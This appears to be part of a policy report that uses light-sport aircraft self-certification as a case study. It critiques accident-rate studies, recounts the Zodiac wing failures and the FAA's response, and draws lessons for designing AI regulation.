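*Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft* (Mills and DeJohn, 2016) compared light-sport aircraft with the rest of private flying. Mills and DeJohn worked at the FAA's medical institute and wanted to know whether it was wise to let more pilots fly without a medical certificate. *A Comparison of Special Category Light-Sport and Corresponding Type-Certificated Aircraft Safety* (Anderson, Stolzer and Boyd, 2018) looked only at factory-built light-sport airplanes and tried to compare them with certified airplanes of the same size.

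Two aviation journalists have made their own estimates. Bertorelli compared fatal accident rates in Aviation Consumer's *LSA Accident Review*. In Kitplanes' *Special Light Sport Airplane Accidents*, Ron Wanttaja, a retired space engineer, compared 417 accidents with those in two common Cessna trainers.

| Study | Light-sport group | Comparison group | All accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
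|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and DeJohn | Factory-built and experimental, 2009–2013 without 2011 | All other personal flying | 29.8 against 12.7 | 5.2 against 2.6 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Factory-built airplanes, 2009–2010 figures | Certified two-seaters of up to 1,321 pounds | 20.2 against 1.3 | Similar share of accidents fatal in both groups |
| Bertorelli | Light-sport segment | All general aviation | Higher for light-sport | 1.6 against 0.93 |
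| Kitplanes | Factory-built airplanes, 2005–2021 | Cessna 152 and 172 | Judged about even | No hourly rate |

The 15-fold difference that Anderson and colleagues report is probably far too large, because they counted accidents and flight hours for different groups of airplanes. They divided the number of accidents in certified airplanes weighing no more than 1,321 pounds by the hours flown by all single-engine piston airplanes with one to three seats. Those hours include flights by the Cessna 152, a very common trainer that weighs 1,670 pounds, but the accident count excludes its accidents.

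The error could account for most of the difference. If airplanes light enough to qualify flew only a tenth of those hours (an invented figure), their accident rate would be 13 per 100,000 hours instead of 1.3. The light-sport rate would then be about 1.6 times as high instead of 15 times. The published figure of 1.3 is also hard to believe, since it would mean that old two-seaters were about ten times safer than the rest of personal flying in Mills and DeJohn's data.

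Mills and DeJohn found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours, 2.3 times the rate for other aircraft. Anderson and colleagues also misquote this finding as a 30-fold increase.

Mills and DeJohn's comparison is sounder, but their headline figure combines factory-built aircraft with experimental ones, many of which owners had built from kits or flown before the category existed. The factory-built aircraft alone had 26.5 accidents per 100,000 hours, still about twice the rate for other personal flying, and 3.8 of those were fatal. The fatal rate is based on only 13 accidents, so its 95% confidence interval is about 2.0 to 6.5. That range includes the rate of 2.6 for other aircraft, so the factory-built aircraft may not have had a higher rate of fatal accidents.

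All of these hourly rates rely on flight hours estimated from the FAA's annual survey of aircraft owners. If the survey had captured only two-thirds of light-sport flying, the true rate for factory-built aircraft would be 17.7 accidents per 100,000 hours instead of 26.5.

The comparison group matters just as much. Bertorelli's figure of 0.93 covers all general aviation, including business jets flown by professional crews. His light-sport figure of 1.6 is well below the 2.6 that Mills and DeJohn found for other personal flying. The two studies used different methods, so this does not show that light-sport aircraft are safer, but it does show that changing the comparison group can easily reverse the result. Bertorelli calls the difference he found marginal because the numbers are so small.

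Wanttaja first compared accidents per registered airplane. The rate for light-sport airplanes was higher than the Cessna 152's but fell towards it over time. He then used FAA estimates suggesting that light-sport aircraft fly 25% more hours a year and are 33% more likely to be active. Together, these imply about 1.66 times as much flying per registered airplane, enough to offset a substantial difference in accidents. But his estimates for the Cessnas came from all piston aircraft. Many 152s belong to flying schools and probably fly more than average, so the adjustment may favour light-sport airplanes.

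### Pilots or airplanes

Some of the extra accidents have more to do with the pilots than the aircraft. Anderson and colleagues found that pilots in light-sport accidents had about half as much experience in that type of airplane as pilots in the comparison group, and were more likely to be students. About 40% of the light-sport accidents happened during landing, and in nearly half of those the pilot misjudged the flare, when the airplane levels off just above the runway.

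However, a design can make such mistakes more likely or more damaging. Anderson and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have fitted weaker landing gear to stay under the weight limit. They also note that the light-sport standards are less strict about stability, which could make an inexperienced pilot more likely to overcorrect near the ground.

Mechanical failures are better evidence about the certification system, because inexperienced pilots do not cause most of them. Wanttaja found that failures unrelated to the engine caused more than twice as large a share of accidents in light-sport airplanes as in either Cessna. Age cannot explain the difference, because the light-sport airplanes were much newer, averaging 350 flight hours at the time of the accident against 10,300 for the 152s. The newness of their designs might, since new designs often have faults that take years to find.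 The FAA has issued 21 airworthiness directives on the 152, which went out of production in the 1980s. The fairest comparison would be with new designs that the FAA had approved, but there are very few.

Light-sport aircraft did better on mechanical engine failures, which caused about half as large a share of accidents as in the Cessna 152. The share was slightly lower still in the Cessna 172. More than 70% of the light-sport fleet uses Rotax four-stroke engines.

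Together, the studies suggest that factory-built light-sport aircraft have had more accidents per hour than other private aircraft, perhaps about twice as many. The evidence that they have had more fatal accidents is weaker. None of the studies separates the effect of self-declaration from the effects of new designs and less experienced pilots.

### The Zodiac break-ups

Investigators traced the failures of one light-sport design to its manufacturer's engineering. Between February 2006 and November 2009, six Zodiac CH 601 XL airplanes broke up in flight in the United States, and others broke up abroad. The Zodiac was sold both as a finished light-sport airplane and as a kit, and both versions had the same wing. *Light Sport Aircraft Structural Safety Record* (Devaris and Wacker, 2008) counted 29 fatal light-sport accidents by July 2008. Four were in-flight break-ups. Three of those involved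 Zodiacs, two of which were factory-built.

The FAA at first blamed pilots for flying too fast, with too much weight or in rough air. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany grounded the airplane in October 2008, although Germany later allowed restricted flights. In April 2009, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, urged the FAA to ground it too. According to AviationPros' *NTSB Asks FAA to Prohibit Further Flight of Light Sport Airplane*, five accidents in the United States and Europe since November 2006 had killed eight people. The FAA set up a special review team in April 2009 but let the airplanes keep flying.

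On November 6, a kit-built Zodiac broke up over Arkansas, killing its pilot. Its navigation unit recorded a gentle climb at about 100 knots, with no sign of a violent manoeuvre. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* concludes that the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the airplane, had begun to flutter. Flutter is a vibration that can grow until the structure breaks. The report attributes it to a wing that was not stiff or strong enough and to ailerons without counterweights.

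The day after the accident, the manufacturer of the factory-built version issued a safety directive that grounded those aircraft until owners modified them. Five days later, the FAA stopped issuing new airworthiness certificates for any version. The directive did not bind owners of kit-built Zodiacs, although the FAA urged them to follow it.

The FAA's *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) gives no single root cause, but it reports that the manufacturer had designed the wing for loads 20–25% lower than the ASTM standard required. The manufacturer's load calculations used an idealised pattern of lift suited to a classroom exercise, and the wrong fuel tank size. It had also set the maximum speed for abrupt manoeuvres at 90 knots, although its own flight tests implied 82. At 90 knots, a pilot could put 4.8 times the force of gravity on a wing designed for 4.0.

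The Zodiac did not comply with the standard in these respects, although its manufacturer had declared that it did. The FAA's engineers found many of the mistakes by reading the company's calculations, so an independent engineer could probably have found them before the first sale. Self-declaration also slowed the response. The review team thought the FAA would probably have issued an airworthiness directive if the Zodiac had been a certified Part 23 airplane.

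The standards had faults too, and 13 of the team's 20 recommendations were about improving them. One requirement was that the force needed to pull back the stick increase with the load on the airplane, but it set no minimum force. The Zodiac met this requirement, yet with weight towards the back of the airplane, the stick became so light that a pilot could overload the wing with little effort. The team recommended adding a minimum force at the maximum permitted load.

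### What the FAA found in the factories

Other manufacturers besides the Zodiac's had trouble proving compliance. Between September 2008 and March 2009, FAA staff visited 14 light-sport manufacturers and 16 distributors in the United States. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Assessment Report* reproduces the May 2010 summary of their findings. Most facilities could not fully show that they could comply with some of the standards, and some lacked basic quality controls. The team concluded that the FAA should reconsider relying solely on manufacturers' statements.

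Poor records do not prove that an airplane is dangerous, but a company with missing records will find it harder to trace a defect, whatever its accident rate. The team also found the companies cooperative and keen to build safe aircraft. In July 2009, after the visits but before the report, FlightGlobal reported FAA administrator Randy Babbitt as saying that accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were "very compatible" with the rest of general aviation. Mills and DeJohn's later figures do not support this for accidents as a whole.

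The FAA responded with a stricter policy in 2012. According to AOPA's *FAA plans greater role in LSA certification*, manufacturers had to be ready to demonstrate compliance to the FAA, and those that could not might lose their place in the category. HeraldNet's *FAA warns sport-plane makers to stop evading rules* reports that some companies had shipped airplanes built in unapproved countries through other countries to hide their origin. The FAA still let manufacturers declare their own compliance without approval of each design, but it added the threat of an inspection.

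### Many new models and a wider category

The light-sport category brought in new airplanes quickly. By January 2010, the FAA had recognised more than 100 new designs and registered more than 1,100 factory-built aircraft. By contrast, it approved no new airplanes under Amendment 64 in that amendment's first three years.

The comparison makes the light-sport category look better than it should, because its airplanes were small and simple, and some were versions of designs already flying in other countries. One was the Zodiac, whose Canadian and European versions had significantly lower weight limits. The FAA found that its wing was not properly designed for the full 1,320 pounds allowed in the United States. The number of models shows how easily companies could enter the market, but it is weak evidence of how original or useful their designs were. Sales were also modest. About 2,500 factory-built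 light-sport airplanes were active in 2016, according to Anderson and colleagues, and Cessna stopped making its Skycatcher after five years.

The weight limit also discouraged some improvements. A stronger wing, sturdier landing gear and a parachute for the whole airplane all add weight, so a designer close to 1,320 pounds had to give up something else to include any of them. The limit was a prescriptive rule in a system that otherwise left manufacturers a lot of freedom.

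In July 2025, the FAA removed the weight limit through its Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule. The FAA's *US Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Improvements* says that lifting the limit allows more safety features. The rule defines the new category largely by stall speed, the slowest speed at which an airplane can stay in the air, and includes airplanes with up to four seats. Limiting stall speed addresses the danger more directly than limiting weight, because an airplane that can fly slowly can also land slowly. But the FAA raised the stall speed limit from 45 knots to 61, measured with the flaps set for landing. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an airplane touching down at 61 knots has about 1.8 times as much energy per pound as one touching down at 45.

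One of the FAA's main reasons for expecting the wider category to be safe was the 20 years of safety data cited in its *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*. But those data come from light two-seaters, and Mills and DeJohn had used some of them to advise caution about letting sport pilots fly larger and more complex aircraft.

The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* gives the better reason. It says the agency wants light-sport aircraft to be a more attractive alternative to aircraft that face looser requirements, such as amateur-built airplanes, which do not have to meet any design standard. By this argument, light-sport aircraft can improve safety even if they are less safe than certified ones, as long as enough of their buyers would otherwise have chosen even less safe aircraft.

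Mills and DeJohn's fatal accident rates allow a rough estimate of how many is enough. They found 6.0 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in experimental light-sport aircraft, 3.8 in factory-built ones and 2.6 in other personal flying. Every 100,000 hours that moved from experimental to factory-built aircraft would avoid 2.2 fatal accidents, and every 100,000 that moved from other personal flying would add 1.2. The switch would save lives if more than

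1.2 ÷ (2.2 + 1.2) ≈ 35%

of the hours came from experimental aircraft. This assumes that the aircraft caused the differences, when some of the risk would move with the pilots, and the rates come from small numbers of accidents. Even so, the FAA could test its argument by asking buyers what they would have flown instead.

MOSAIC also gave light-sport aircraft a structure like Amendment 64's. A new Part 22 contains the broad requirements, and the FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft* lists the ASTM standards the agency accepts as means of compliance. Manufacturers still declare their own compliance. The certification changes took effect on July 24, 2026, so there is no useful accident record yet.

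### Evidence from other industries

Outside aviation, researchers have better data on how rules affect innovation than on how they affect rare disasters. According to the National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries, rules meant to prevent catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess because catastrophes are rare with or without the rules. The committee was asked to compare the advantages of prescriptive and performance-based rules. It did not conclude that either type was better overall, and advised regulators to choose according to the hazard, the industry and their own ability to enforce the rule.

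Pollution is easier to study because power plants emit it every day. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) examines patents and operating data for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired plants. Before 1990, US rules in effect required new plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. The law then moved to tradable permits, which let plants choose how to cut emissions and sell any permits they did not need.

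Inventors filed more scrubber patents under the older rules than under the permits that followed. But the earlier inventions mostly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while the later ones made them remove more pollution. Flexibility changed the direction of innovation more than the amount. The permits also rewarded a plant for every extra ton it removed, which most performance-based safety rules do not do. An airplane that easily exceeds a requirement gets the same certificate as one that barely meets it.

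Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) shows that innovators can also benefit from detailed guidance. Stern studied high-risk medical devices in the United States and found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay. Approval times fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines for that kind of device. This matches the early experience with Amendment 64, when applicants did not know what reviewers would accept. The benefit of clear guidelines may also help explain why so many companies entered the light-sport market, where a complete standard was available from the start.

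*The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets* (Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo, 2017) used a survey of German companies to compare how government regulation and formal industry standards affect innovation. In uncertain markets, regulation was associated with less efficient innovation and standards with more efficient innovation. In stable markets, the pattern reversed. Frontier AI is an uncertain market, so the result favours leaving technical detail to standards that are easy to revise. But the survey measured what companies got for their spending on innovation, not the safety of their products.

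The best evidence on management-based rules also comes from pollution regulation. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared manufacturing plants in US states that required them to plan reductions in toxic chemicals with plants in other states. Toxic releases fell more in the states with planning laws, but the difference was visible only for about the first six years. Plants may have found the cheap improvements first and then had little reason to look for expensive ones. A rule that requires AI developers to keep rewriting risk plans could lose its effect in the same way.

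### Separating the rule from everything else

Most of these studies compare companies or products that also differed in other ways, so they are better evidence that a type of rule was correlated with a result than that it caused the result. The light-sport category is especially difficult because in 2004 the FAA changed who checked the design, how much training pilots needed and whether they saw a doctor, and the airplanes were also new. Even with perfect accident data, we could not tell how much each change contributed.

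Researchers could come closer to isolating the effect of outside approval by comparing mechanical failures in light-sport and certified versions of the same airplane, adjusting for age and use. Tecnam, an Italian manufacturer, has sold versions of its P2008 in both categories. Researchers would need many such pairs, because failures are rare in any one model.

Random assignment provides even stronger evidence. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces that California had randomly chosen for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They report that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Like the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, this study tested whether independent checks work,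 not how to word a requirement. The evidence for independent checks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one type of rule, and such checks can catch mistakes like the Zodiac's faulty calculations.

An AI regulator could run a similar experiment from its first year. It could give every model a standard review, choose half at random for a second review by a separate team, and count the serious faults that only the second team found. With 20 models a year, the regulator could learn fairly soon whether its standard reviews were missing serious faults, though it would learn nothing about the rate of catastrophes.
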